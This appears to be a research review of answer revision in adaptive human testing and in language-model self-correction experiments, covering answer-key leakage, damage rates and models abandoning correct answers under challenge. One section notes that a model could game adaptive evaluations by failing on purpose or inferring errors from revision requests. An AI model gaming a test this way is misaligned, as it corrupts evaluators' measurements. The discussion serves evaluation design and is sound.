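In *Can Examinees Use a Review Option to Obtain Positively Biased Ability Estimates*, Vispoel, Rocklin and colleagues (1999) found that the strategy inflated some estimates and deflated others, in both simulated and live tests. The outcome depended partly on the scoring method. A Bayesian method combines the answers with an assumption about how ability varies in the population, which pulls the estimate for a perfect paper towards the average. The outcome also depended on the examinee's true ability, the precision of the estimate, the kind of decision based on it, and how well the examinee could carry out the strategy, since someone who doesn't know the right answer can't be sure of avoiding it.

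Cui, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of Algorithms that Allow Item Review in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, simulated a 30-question test taken by 10,000 examinees whose average ability was 0, with a standard deviation of 1. When everyone used Wainer's strategy under free review, scores rose by an average of only 0.13, but the typical error rose from 0.22 to 0.87. Strong examinees tended to gain and weak ones to lose, presumably because weak examinees slip more often on easy questions. The small change in the average therefore greatly understates how much the strategy distorted individual scores.

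In the same simulation, answering at random and correcting the answers later raised scores by 0.21, more than failing on purpose did. Random answering is also quicker and hard to tell apart from genuine rushing.

### Reading the next question as a verdict

Kingsbury pointed out another weakness in 1996. If the next question seems easier, the last answer was probably wrong, and an examinee who notices this can go back and change it. The easier question is in effect unintended external feedback.

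The gain from this strategy was only 0.05 in the simulations by Cui and colleagues. Late in a test, consecutive questions differ little in difficulty, so the signal is weak. Even a clear signal would help little, because ruling out one of five options raises the chance of guessing correctly only from 20% to 25%.

Real examinees do worse than the simulated ones. Vispoel, Clough and colleagues (2002), in *Can Examinees Use Judgments of Item Difficulty to Improve Proficiency Estimates*, taught two versions of the strategy to some examinees and let others review as they liked. The untrained group gained more from review, largely because the trained examinees misjudged which questions were harder. Vispoel, Clough and Bleiler (2005), in *A Closer Look at Using Judgments of Item Difficulty to Change Answers*, tried six versions. The best prompted examinees to change an answer only when they were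 unsure of it and sure about the difficulty, but it produced no average gain.

These results are reassuring about people taking vocabulary tests, but they are weaker evidence that the leak is harmless in general. The examinees had the information and failed to use it. A language model might judge difficulty better and so be able to use it.

### Limiting review without banning it

Stocking proposed several compromises in 1997, and the most successful divides the test into blocks. Examinees can change any answer within the current block but can't return to a finished one. Those who deliberately answer wrong to get easy questions therefore get them only until the block ends, when the program adjusts the difficulty based on their corrected answers.

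Cui and colleagues compared this with other rules. In every row of the table except the first, all examinees use Wainer's strategy. The "five changes" rule allows up to five corrections at the end and excludes from scoring some of the questions that followed a changed answer.

| Review rule | Typical error | Average inflation |
|---|---|---|
| No review, honest answers | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Free review at the end | 0.87 | 0.13 |
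| Five changes at the end | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Two blocks of 15 questions | 0.36 | −0.01 |
| Three blocks of 10 | 0.28 | −0.01 |
| Six blocks of five | 0.23 | 0.00 |

With blocks of five questions, scores were almost as accurate when every examinee cheated as when honest examinees had no review. Blocks don't stop Kingsbury's strategy, because the next question is usually in the same block. The strategy still gained examinees 0.05 under every version.

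Limiting review to blocks of questions seems to do very little harm when examinees are honest. Vispoel, Hendrickson and Bleiler's *Limiting Answer Review and Change on Computerized Adaptive Vocabulary Tests* (2000) compared no review, review within blocks of five or ten questions, and full review of all 40. It found no reliable differences in ability estimates, measurement error or testing time, and nearly all examinees felt they had enough opportunity to review. *Introducing a blocked procedure in nonparametric CD-CAT* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) simulated a different kind of adaptive test, which diagnoses the particular skills a student has mastered. Larger blocks slightly reduced accuracy, but less so when the test was longer or the questions were better.

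A tester can also limit the number of changes. Stocking simulated a 28-question test under the worst-case assumption that every change turns a wrong answer right. A limit of two changes let strong examinees gain about two points on the test's score scale, but limits of seven or more let them gain far more. The GMAT, an adaptive admissions test for business schools, now lets candidates review as many questions as they like but change up to three answers in each section of 20 to 23 questions, according to GMAC's *Exam Structure, Content & Features*. The previous version allowed no review (GMAC, 2024).

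Another defence prevents examinees from getting an easy test by failing on purpose. Olea and colleagues knew of one adaptive test in real use that allowed review, a certification exam for medical laboratory staff. If an examinee's share of right answers falls too low, the program stops matching questions to the examinee's estimated ability and gives questions pitched at the pass mark instead.

Han's "item pocket", proposed in 2013, lets examinees set aside a few questions and come back to them at any time. The program ignores pocketed questions when it chooses the next one, which defeats both strategies because examinees can't lower the difficulty with a false answer or learn anything about a pocketed question from the one that follows. In simulations of a 40-question test, pockets holding two or four questions introduced no noticeable bias, and measurement error rose only slightly. However,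 examinees can't correct an answer once they confirm it.

In *Sequential Design for Computerized Adaptive Testing that Allows for Response Revision*, Wang, Fellouris and Chang (2015) let examinees revise at any time and count every answer towards the score, including those later changed. Their statistical model gives each option its own probability at each level of ability. When an examinee revises, the model removes the options already tried and rescales the probabilities of the rest. A corrected mistake then earns partial credit, but the mistake still counts, so examinees are penalized for answering wrongly on purpose. On a question with m options, examinees can revise at most m − 2 times, since after m − 1 different answers only one option remains.

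As the number of questions grows, this estimate converges on the examinee's true ability. If revisions are also few compared with questions, it becomes as precise as one from an ordinary adaptive test. The method doesn't require data on how often people change right answers to wrong ones, or wrong to right, on each question, which the authors think would be infeasible to collect on a large scale. The guarantee assumes that answers follow the model, but the first answers of someone failing on purpose do not, so the method penalizes that person rather than recovering their true ability. Their later paper, *Statistical Foundations for Computerized Adaptive Testing with Response Revision* (2019), extends the approach to more scoring models and simulates different test-taking strategies.

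### Answering until correct

On some tests, examinees learn at once that an answer is wrong and can try again. *Computer-Administered Test to Learn* describes a version in which the program removes each wrong option after the examinee picks it, ideally with an explanation, and presents the question again. The examinee can't move on without finding the right answer, so has no reason to return to the question later. The score is the number of wrong options left at the end. On a four-option question, a correct answer earns 3 points on the first try, 2 on the second, 1 on the third and 0 on the fourth.

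Suppose a typical examinee has a 50% chance of answering correctly on the first try, and the three wrong options are equally tempting, at about 17% each. After one wrong answer, the chance that the next answer is right is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.17 + 0.17), or 60%. After two, it is 75%. The examinee scores 3 points 50% of the time, 2 points 30% of the time, 1 point 15% of the time and 0 points 5% of the time, for an average of 2.25.

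Blind guessing succeeds on the second try only 33% of the time, so a higher success rate is evidence of partial knowledge that ordinary marking ignores. However, blind guessing also averages 1.5 points out of 3, or 50%, compared with 25% on an ordinary four-option test. Anyone who didn't know the format would mistake that 50% for moderate competence.

Second tries are also less informative when one wrong option is much more tempting than the others. In another example from the same source, half of examinees say correctly that acid turns litmus red, 40% say blue, and the rest say black or white. Once the program has ruled out blue, the model's predicted chance of choosing red is 83%, though the examinee may have learned the answer only from the feedback. The explanations may also teach examinees something that helps on later questions, which is welcome in a classroom quiz but changes the ability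 the test is supposed to measure.

### What carries over to other evaluations

Limits on revision matter most when later questions depend on earlier answers. On a fixed list of unrelated questions, letting a model return to the first after seeing the last does not give it an easier test to exploit, and the main drawback is the extra time. *Leveraging computerized adaptive testing for cost-effective evaluation of large language models* applies adaptive tests to language models, and free revision in such tests would make scores vulnerable to Wainer's strategy. The same risk would arise in a staged task where the next stage depends on performance in the last. The block results suggest keeping stages short and closing each one to revision before the next begins.

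Examiners who keep the first response can see where a gain came from. Lunz and colleagues could tell that most of their 0.08 gap existed before students changed any answers only because they had saved each student's record before and after review. Saved answers also help expose manipulation. No student in their experiment changed more than 16 of 95 answers, so someone who went from nearly all wrong to nearly all right would have stood out.

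A revision rule can leak information in ways less obvious than Kingsbury's. If an evaluator asks a model to reconsider only when its answer is wrong, the model can infer from the request that it made a mistake. A test that offers a hint or an easier task after each failure may also reward failing, and a model trained on its scores could learn to fail without anything like a plan to cheat. An evaluator can check for this before running the real test, much as Cui and colleagues did, by scoring a scripted test-taker that gives wrong or random answers first and its best answers on revision. If it scores higher this way than by giving its best answers from the start, the rule needs changing.

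## Experiments that ask a model to revise its answer

Exam takers usually choose which answers to revisit, but most experiments on language models make the model reconsider every answer. A flaw in several influential early experiments made this forced revision look much more useful than it was.

### Answer, critique, revise

In the standard protocol, the model answers a question, critiques its answer, then answers again with the critique in view. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran up to two rounds of critique and revision, so a final answer took up to five calls to the model instead of one.

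One of their school arithmetic problems was about the cost of gift bags for a party with 16 invited guests, a quarter of whom would not come. GPT-3.5 allowed for the absent guests twice and answered $18. When the researchers asked it to find problems with its answer, it found the mistake and corrected the total to $24. However, on a problem about the price of yogurt, it reported a mistake in a correct solution.

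### How an answer key inflates the gain

Several early studies reported large gains from revision. Huang and colleagues found that some of them used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. If the current answer was right, the experimenter kept it, so the model had no chance to change it to a wrong one.

They then ran the protocol with and without the answer key. On CommonSenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions with five options each, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the key. Without it, accuracy fell to 38.1% after one round and was 41.8% after two.

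In the worked example from the first section, revision took a model from 80 right answers to 76. If the experiment had used an answer key to exclude right answers from revision, the same model would have finished with 84 without being any better at revising.

When an answer key is used to decide which answers a model revises, even random guessing can raise accuracy. With a key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Suppose each wrong answer were instead replaced with a random pick from the options not yet tried. The first guess would fix a quarter of the wrong answers and the second a third of the rest, raising accuracy to 81.9% and then 87.9%. Guessing could therefore account for 12 of the 14 points GPT-3.5 gained.

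*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* found the same problem in two influential methods. RCI used the answer key to decide when to stop revising, and Reflexion generated its feedback by comparing the model's answers with the key. Neither result can show that a model corrects itself, because both methods relied on correct answers that someone who needed the model would not have.

Some recent studies still give a second attempt only to answers already marked wrong. This is a reasonable way to measure the repair rate, but it leaves the damage rate unknown, and the score rises if the model repairs even one answer.

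### Gains that come from a poor first attempt

Revision also looks more effective than it is when the first prompt does not clearly state a requirement. In one test of the Self-Refine method, the model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt did not make clear that every word had to appear, but the critique step had the model identify missing words. When Huang and colleagues reran the test with GPT-3.5, revision raised the share of words used from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they told the model at the start to include all the words, it used 81.8% of them on its first attempt, and revision lowered that to 75.1%.

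A fair test also has to account for the extra computation that revision uses. Huang and colleagues compared a debate between copies of GPT-3.5, which criticised one another's answers, with a majority vote among independent answers. With nine responses each, the debate scored 83.0% and the vote scored 88.2% on GSM8K, a school arithmetic benchmark.

Both problems make the results of *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) hard to interpret. The paper compared many correction methods on seven datasets and averaged the results over several models. Changes in accuracy ranged from a gain of 22.1 points for Self-Refine on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, to a loss of 18.8 points for Reflexion without external tools on GSM8K. Accuracy on GPQA was 18.6% before revision, below the 25% expected from guessing among the usual four options, so the first prompt may have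 been at fault. On GSM8K, telling models to reason step by step raised accuracy by 5.5 points, almost as much as the 5.8 points gained with the best revision method.

### Where unaided revision helps

Stav and colleagues looked for tasks on which models could improve their answers without an answer key or any other outside help. They tested Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro Preview partway through the study, so the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the remaining benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

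The benchmarks were 234 satisfiability problems, about 900 reasoning problems from BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), 200 multiple-choice questions from HLE, and three word games. Scores rose in 31 of the 35 combinations of model and benchmark, and Stav and colleagues counted 19 of those gains as statistically significant.

| Model | Satisfiability | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
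| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 (32.5, 2.1) | 17.0 → 25.7 (12.7, 4.1) | 27.8 → 26.5 (8.5, 9.8) | 9.5 → 12.5 (9.0, 6.0) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 (22.6, 0.4) | 38.2 → 43.4 (14.8, 9.6) | 42.0 → 47.8 (15.5, 9.8) | 16.5 → 23.5 (15.5, 8.5) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 (17.9, 0.0) | 28.8 → 31.9 (9.9, 6.8) | 35.0 → 34.5 (12.8, 13.3) | 11.0 → 13.5 (11.0, 8.5) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 (14.5, 0.4) | 35.3 → 47.0 (14.1, 2.4) | 39.0 → 42.8 (7.0, 3.3) | 13.5 → 20.0 (15.0, 8.5) |
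| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 (3.0, 0.0) | 80.9 → 82.3 (1.8, 0.4) | 84.0 → 85.1 (4.0, 2.9) | 34.2 → 35.4 (10.6, 9.3) |

*Accuracy before and after revision, in percent. Brackets give the percentage of all items that went from wrong to right, then from right to wrong.*

Revision damaged at most 2.1% of items on the satisfiability problems and between 6.0% and 9.3% on HLE. The gap is far wider in the repair and damage rates calculated from the same outcomes, because the models had few right answers on HLE to lose.

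| Model | Repair rate, satisfiability | Damage rate, satisfiability | Repair rate, HLE | Damage rate, HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 49.7% | 6.2% | 9.9% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 57.6% | 0.7% | 18.6% | 51.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.7% | 0% | 12.4% | 77.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68.0% | 0.5% | 17.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 100% | 0% | 16.0% | 27.3% |

A model can check a satisfiability solution one condition at a time, which gives it a good reason to keep a correct answer. On expert questions, which allow no such check, four of the five models abandoned more than half of their correct answers.

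Stav and colleagues looked for the same pattern within BBEH, which has 23 kinds of task. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate how easily someone could verify an answer to each kind. The ratings correlated at 0.65 with the average gain from revision. Logic-grid puzzles gained 16.2 points, and film recommendations lost 4.3. But verifiability doesn't fully explain the gains, because the two models rated the logic-grid puzzles only 36 out of 100 for ease of checking. The task they rated easiest to check, which involves matching brackets, gained just 3.1 points.

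In the word games, how much a model revised did not reliably predict whether revision helped. Claude Haiku changed 98.7% of its clues in Codenames, a word-association game, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Gemini Flash Lite changed 85.0% of its clues, and its score rose from 1.20 to 1.29.

The benchmarks are harder to compare because their critique prompts differed. For satisfiability and BBEH, the model could report that the answer was correct or had no errors. The HLE prompt contained instructions to identify flaws and provide only a critique, and didn't mention that there might be no flaws. This wording may have caused some of the damage on HLE, but probably not all of it, since Claude Haiku also lost 38% of its right answers on BBEH's multiple-choice questions, where it could report no errors. Running the HLE questions with the BBEH prompts would help show how much of the damage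 comes from the wording.

Some of the gains may also reflect weak first prompts. The satisfiability critique included an instruction to check each condition in turn, which the first prompt lacked. On BBEH, the first prompt described the model as a "precise short-answer engine", and only the final prompt included permission to think step by step.

### A gain that conceals heavy losses

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite made the largest gain on HLE, from 16.5% to 23.5%. It kept 16 of its 33 right answers and lost 17, but corrected 31 of its 167 wrong answers. The score rose because the model started with five times as many wrong answers as right ones, so correcting 19% of the wrong answers outweighed losing 52% of the right ones.

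If the two rates held, a second revision would raise accuracy to 25.6% and a third to 26.2%. With further revisions, accuracy would approach the limit given by the formula in the first section, 0.186/(0.186 + 0.515), or about 26.5%.

The rates also show how much the second answer depends on the first. After revision, Flash Lite was right on 48.5% of the questions it had first answered correctly and 18.6% of those it had first answered incorrectly. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 22.7% and 12.4%. We would expect some gap even if a model answered again from scratch, because some questions are easier than others. Claude Haiku's small gap is therefore little evidence that it used its correct first answers as a starting point.

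Even Flash Lite's seven-point rise could be due to chance. The model made 31 helpful changes and 17 harmful ones. If both kinds were equally likely, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 6% of the time. Stav and colleagues mark the gain as significant at the 5% level, which would fit a test that looked only for improvement.

### Whether stronger models repair fewer of their errors

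Li reported that the most accurate of three models corrected the smallest share of its errors on 500 of the harder GSM8K problems.

| Model | Accuracy | Errors repaired | Repair rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 45 of 168 | 26.8% (20–34%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 43 of 148 | 29.1% (22–37%) |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 5 of 30 | 16.7% (6–35%) |

Li's explanation is that strong models make fewer but "deeper" errors. A weak model may make a calculation mistake and catch it on a second look. A strong model calculates well, so its remaining errors tend to come from misunderstanding the problem, and rereading the solution may not help.

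The idea is plausible, but this evidence for it is weak. DeepSeek's rate is based on five repairs out of 30 errors, and the intervals overlap. If its true rate were 28%, the other two models' combined rate, it would still repair five or fewer of 30 errors about one time in eight.

The evidence on error types is weaker still. Li had each model classify its own errors, although Claude recognised only 10% of its wrong solutions as wrong when asked. DeepSeek's errors supposedly divide into 44% misreadings, 33% faulty logic and 22% miscalculations. A sample of 30 errors cannot produce those percentages, and the smallest sample that can is nine. The figures for the other two models could come from samples of only eight, but also from larger ones.

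The newer models that Stav and colleagues tested do not show the paradox. On satisfiability problems, the repair rate broadly rises with accuracy, from 49.7% for Mistral Large to 100% for Gemini Pro, although Gemini Pro had only seven errors to repair. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) also found that larger models within each family benefited more from its method, which passes a model's own account of what went wrong on to the next attempt.

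A stronger model is probably better at repairing a given error, but the errors it still makes are probably harder to repair. Which effect is larger may depend on the task. None of these experiments compared models only on questions that all the models first got wrong, which would have held difficulty roughly constant.

In Li's experiment, Claude repaired 29% of its errors but recognised only 10% of them as errors, so it must often have solved the problem again rather than found the mistake. Li also had the models point to the faulty step before correcting it. GPT-3.5 and Claude then repaired a smaller share of their errors, but DeepSeek repaired eight errors instead of five, although Li's summary says that the hints hurt every model.

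### Reflection on open-ended work

An open-ended task has many acceptable answers, so a model can't succeed by ruling out options. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to produce trick questions for a psychological test. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the ball's price is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. The models had to produce questions with the same kind of trap, without copying any from published versions of the test.

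Each model wrote four questions, and the researchers asked it to explain any failures and try those again. The average pass rate rose from 23.0% to 44.1%. Only failed questions were retried, so the rate could not fall. If retries had passed at the same 23% rate as first attempts, the overall rate would have reached about 41%, so most of the gain looks like the effect of having a second attempt.

The details support this reading. When a retry failed, it broke the same rule as before 85.4% of the time, compared with about 75% expected by chance. Simply asking a model to replace its failed questions worked about as well as having it first write itself instructions or keywords. A written explanation of the failure yielded roughly one extra question. The grading is somewhat uncertain because three of the tested models also served as the judges, and they agreed only moderately with human graders.

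The gain from revision also depended on the type of task. When the models had to invent questions, the pass rate rose from 17.2% to 28.1%, slightly less than fresh attempts with the same chance of success would have achieved. When they could adapt existing trick questions, it rose from 28.9% to 60.2%, more than fresh attempts would have achieved.

### When the feedback is right and the model still fails

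Two recent studies suggest that models often revise poorly even when given accurate feedback, so an inability to find their own errors may not fully explain the problem.

In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) had small models retry only the questions they had answered wrong. Before each retry, the model saw the right answer and wrote itself a hint that did not reveal it. Even with this unusually generous help, and with no right answers retried, average accuracy rose by only 4.4 points. Longer hints were associated with smaller gains, and many of them contained repetition or irrelevant text. The study did not test retries without a hint, so some of the gain may have come from the second try itself. The models had at most 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so the result may not apply to larger ones.

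In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models, including some much stronger ones. The tasks set precise rules for a text, such as an exact word count, required words in particular positions, or a fixed number of sentences with certain words forbidden. After each draft, a program listed every rule the text still broke, and the model could revise up to eight times.

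Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Size did not explain all of the variation, since Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 75.8% of the time and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B 72.6%. The quality of the first draft did not explain all of it either, since Llama 3.1 8B still led each of three other small models by at least 42 points when both models revised the same drafts.

Depending on the type of task, between 79% and 90% of failed runs contained an exact copy of an earlier draft. Jiang and colleagues tried deleting the earlier conversation while keeping the current draft and its feedback. On the word-count task, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's chance of escaping the repetition on its next revision by 42 percentage points, but raised its chance of eventually succeeding by only 11 points.

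Revision stopped at the first successful draft, so this experiment also can't show whether further revision would damage a successful draft. The stopping rule is fair here because a real user could run the same program, count the words and stop. It would leak information only if the stop signal depended on something the user wouldn't have.

Given these results, evaluators could greatly understate what the strongest models can do if they leave out feedback that a user would have. Weaker models can fail even with perfect feedback, so evaluators can't assume that a model would have passed if it had known what was wrong.

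### How a request to revise can signal an error

In ordinary conversation, people question answers they doubt, so a challenge is evidence that the answer is wrong. Suppose an assistant gets 80 of 100 answers right, and users question 8 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones. Of the 14 questioned answers, 57% are right, compared with 80% of all answers. In this example, a questioned answer is still more likely to be right than wrong, so the challenge alone doesn't justify abandoning it.

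When an experimenter questions all 100 answers, being questioned is no longer evidence of a mistake, because 80% of the questioned answers are right. A model whose training reflects ordinary conversation may still respond as though a mistake were likely. The resulting damage comes partly from misreading the request, and it might not occur if the model were allowed to revise but not asked to.

*Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenges without new information led models to abandon right answers but did not correct wrong ones, and asking the question again did not correct them either. When a user also named an alternative answer, that answer had far more influence than the expression of doubt. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, compared "Are you sure?" with "You are wrong!" on 200 reasoning and mathematics questions. Some models abandoned right answers under this pressure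 and others largely resisted it, and their initial accuracy did not explain the difference. "You are wrong!" is false feedback whenever the answer is right, so it tests resistance to pressure more than skill at revision.

*Who Flips?* (2026) presented models with counterarguments and found that phrases such as "you are right" were about six times as common when the model changed its answer as when it kept it. Models were also more likely to change answers they had initially hedged more. That could be a sensible response to doubt, like that of the exam takers who revisited the answers they were least sure of, but only if the hedged answers were less accurate.

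Milder wording doesn't have a consistent effect. Huang and colleagues tried three critique prompts on two models, with these results after one round.

| Critique prompt | GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | GPT-4-Turbo, CommonSenseQA | Llama 2, GSM8K | Llama 2, CommonSenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 91.5% | 84.0% | 62.0% | 64.0% |
| The answer may be right or wrong; report serious problems | 88.0% | 81.5% | 43.5% | 37.5% |
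| Decide whether the answer is right; if not, find the problems | 90.0% | 74.5% | 46.5% | 26.0% |
| Verify whether the answer is right and explain | 91.0% | 81.5% | 58.0% | 24.0% |

Every version of the request lowered accuracy. On arithmetic, the request to verify and explain reduced accuracy the least for both models, but on CommonSenseQA it reduced Llama 2's accuracy the most. An evaluator who tried only one wording on one benchmark could easily misjudge which wording does the least harm.

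Zhang ran a larger comparison using 11 models and five revision instructions. The models revised the same first answers to BoolQ, the yes-or-no reading benchmark, so any differences came from the revision step. All five instructions lowered average accuracy. The neutral instruction lowered it least, and more forceful instructions to switch answers increased harmful changes more than helpful ones.

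A request can also offer both choices explicitly. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), an experiment on talking models out of right answers, ends its challenges with "Do you want to keep or change your answer?" Even with such neutral-sounding wording, it matters how the software handles the reply. In one of Zhang's tests, OLMo-3-7B had to reply KEEP or CHANGE after each GSM8K answer. It explicitly kept 869 answers. For another 432, it gave no clear decision, and the software kept the first answer by default. The model had the same 533 right answers before and after revision, and it corrected none of its 786 wrong ones. A reader who saw only the unchanged score might conclude that the model couldn't revise, even though a third of the kept answers were kept by default.

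Choosing which answers to revise can matter more than the revision itself. Zhang also trained a separate program to make that choice from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. Revising every BoolQ answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B from 80.8% to 72.3%, but revising only the selected ones raised it to 86.0%. But on a causal reasoning benchmark, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B from 56.1% to 83.7%, while revising only the selected ones left it at 56.1%. Zhang describes the selection results as exploratory. They also reflect the program's choices rather than the model's, so they don't show how well either model would choose which answers to revise.

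## Revision inside a model's reasoning before it answers

A reasoning model can backtrack inside its trace, so an evaluation that accepts only one submission still allows revision. Researchers have tried to measure how much revision adds to the score by comparing the first answer in each trace with the last.

### First answers and final answers

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight open reasoning models, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. They numbered the lines of each trace and had another language model mark every line that gave a possible final answer, right or wrong. This task required identifying what the question asked for, but not solving it. The researchers counted everything after the first marked line as reflection.

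Over 90% of reflections ended with the same answer as before. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Averaged over the five sets, final answers were 1.4 to 3.5 points more accurate than first answers, and reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Olympiad Bench | MATH500 | Average of five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.6 → 90.0 | 78.4 → 82.6 | 95.2 → 98.4 | 89.1 → 90.6 |
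| Magistral Small | 83.8 → 84.2 | 68.9 → 77.5 | 94.0 → 97.0 | 82.0 → 85.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.7 → 82.1 | 72.7 → 80.3 | 92.2 → 97.4 | 81.2 → 84.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76.4 → 78.5 | 67.7 → 73.5 | 90.9 → 93.9 | 79.3 → 82.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 53.3 → 52.1 | 59.0 → 64.3 | 85.2 → 90.8 | 61.5 → 64.4 |

*Accuracy of the first and final answers in the trace, in percent. AIME is a difficult American contest for school students, and MATH500 is an easier set.*

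A gain of a few percentage points in accuracy can remove a large share of a strong model's errors. DeepSeek-R1's error rate fell from 4.8% to 1.6% on MATH500 but barely changed on AIME 2024.

Some of these gains may be measurement error, though. Human checkers accepted 94% of the extracted answers, so the extractor's error rate was larger than most of the gains. If it recorded an incomplete answer as the first one, the complete version would look like a correction. In a separate experiment that provides a partial check, a small detector stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer. Average accuracy fell by 3.8 points, from 84.7% to 80.9%, close to the 3.5 points that reflection seemed to add. The two results differ much more on individual sets. Stopping early lowered accuracy by 4.2 points on AIME 2024, where reflection had seemed to add 0.4, and by 3.3 points on Olympiad Bench, where reflection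 had seemed to add 7.6. An average gain of a few points is therefore better supported than the figure for any one set.

*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in three open models with 32 billion parameters each, tested on mathematics, science and general knowledge. Between 84% and 89% of traces contained only one distinct answer, although the models proposed an answer 5.7 to 10.2 times per trace on average. The researchers left out traces that hit the token limit before reaching an answer, which may have included some where the model kept switching answers. Neither study covers the strongest closed models of 2026, so it is uncertain whether those models also spend most of their reflection confirming a first answer.

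When models do revise inside a trace, they seem to do little damage. *REIN* (2026) trains models to reflect on a draft answer and abstain when it is unreliable. The trained models corrected 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and made 22 of 2,454 right drafts wrong (0.9%). That damage rate is far lower than when models were forced to revise their answers to expert questions, although those questions were much harder. *Know When to Stop* (2026) uses the term "answer drift" for a trace that reaches the right answer but ends on a wrong one.

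### Corrections made before the first answer

Comparing first and final answers misses any backtracking before the first answer. Suppose a model sets up an equation, gets a negative length, traces the error to a misread diagram and starts again. If it then reaches the right answer, Kang and colleagues' method records a correct first answer. DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 11,823 tokens before its first answer on AIME 2025, enough to contain many false starts.

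*ReasoningFlow* (2026), which maps how the steps of a trace depend on one another, looked at these earlier corrections. Where a model explicitly corrected a step, 64% of the original steps were correct, compared with 84% of the corrected ones. The corrected steps also fed into a correct final answer more often (20% against 5%).

Cheng and colleagues' experiments offer some evidence that early backtracking matters more than late backtracking. They asked each model to rate its confidence after each proposed answer, then compared the internal activations that went with high and low ratings. Adding the difference to the activations made the model more likely to settle on an answer, and subtracting it made backtracking more likely. When they added it after an answer appeared mid-trace, the rest of the trace shrank by 1,323 tokens on average, with little loss of accuracy. When they added it from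 the start, traces were 8% to 20% shorter, but average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 points.

The largest loss was on AIME 2026, where Olmo 3 32B fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that early overconfidence stopped the model from backtracking at pivotal steps. That is plausible, but the drop amounts to six of 120 traces. Delaying the intervention by 5,000 tokens restored most of Olmo's accuracy, which fits their explanation, but another of the three models was less accurate on AIME with the delay than without it.

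### Planted errors and the word "Wait"

Reasoning traces don't show whether a model that left an error alone could have corrected it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by planting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continued. The errors ranged from a wrong answer to 1 + 1 to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions.

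Tsui defines a model's "blind spot" as

1 − (accuracy when the error is in its own text) / (accuracy when the error is in the user's text).

A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 20% of its own has a blind spot of 1 − 20/80, or 75%. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%. A lack of knowledge can't explain the gap, because the models could correct the same errors when they came from a user.

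Appending the word "Wait" to the model's erroneous text reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. It brought ordinary models close to their reasoning counterparts.

| Model | Ordinary reply | With "Wait" appended | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

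*Accuracy after a planted error in the model's own text, averaged over three datasets.*

Reasoning models had a small blind spot or a negative one, meaning they corrected errors in their own text more often than errors in the user's. Tsui attributes the difference to training data. The typical example in the ordinary instruction datasets examined contains no words such as "Wait" or "However", while the typical trace in two large collections of reasoning traces contains between 30 and 170. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, almost none of them mathematical, cut its blind spot by 76.0% on the benchmark's arithmetic and mathematics problems.

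The benchmark is weaker evidence of how often models miss their own mistakes in practice. Tsui took errors that models had actually made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may not have known how to fix the rest. Tsui therefore treats the 64.5% figure as a result of the controlled design rather than an estimate of failures in use.

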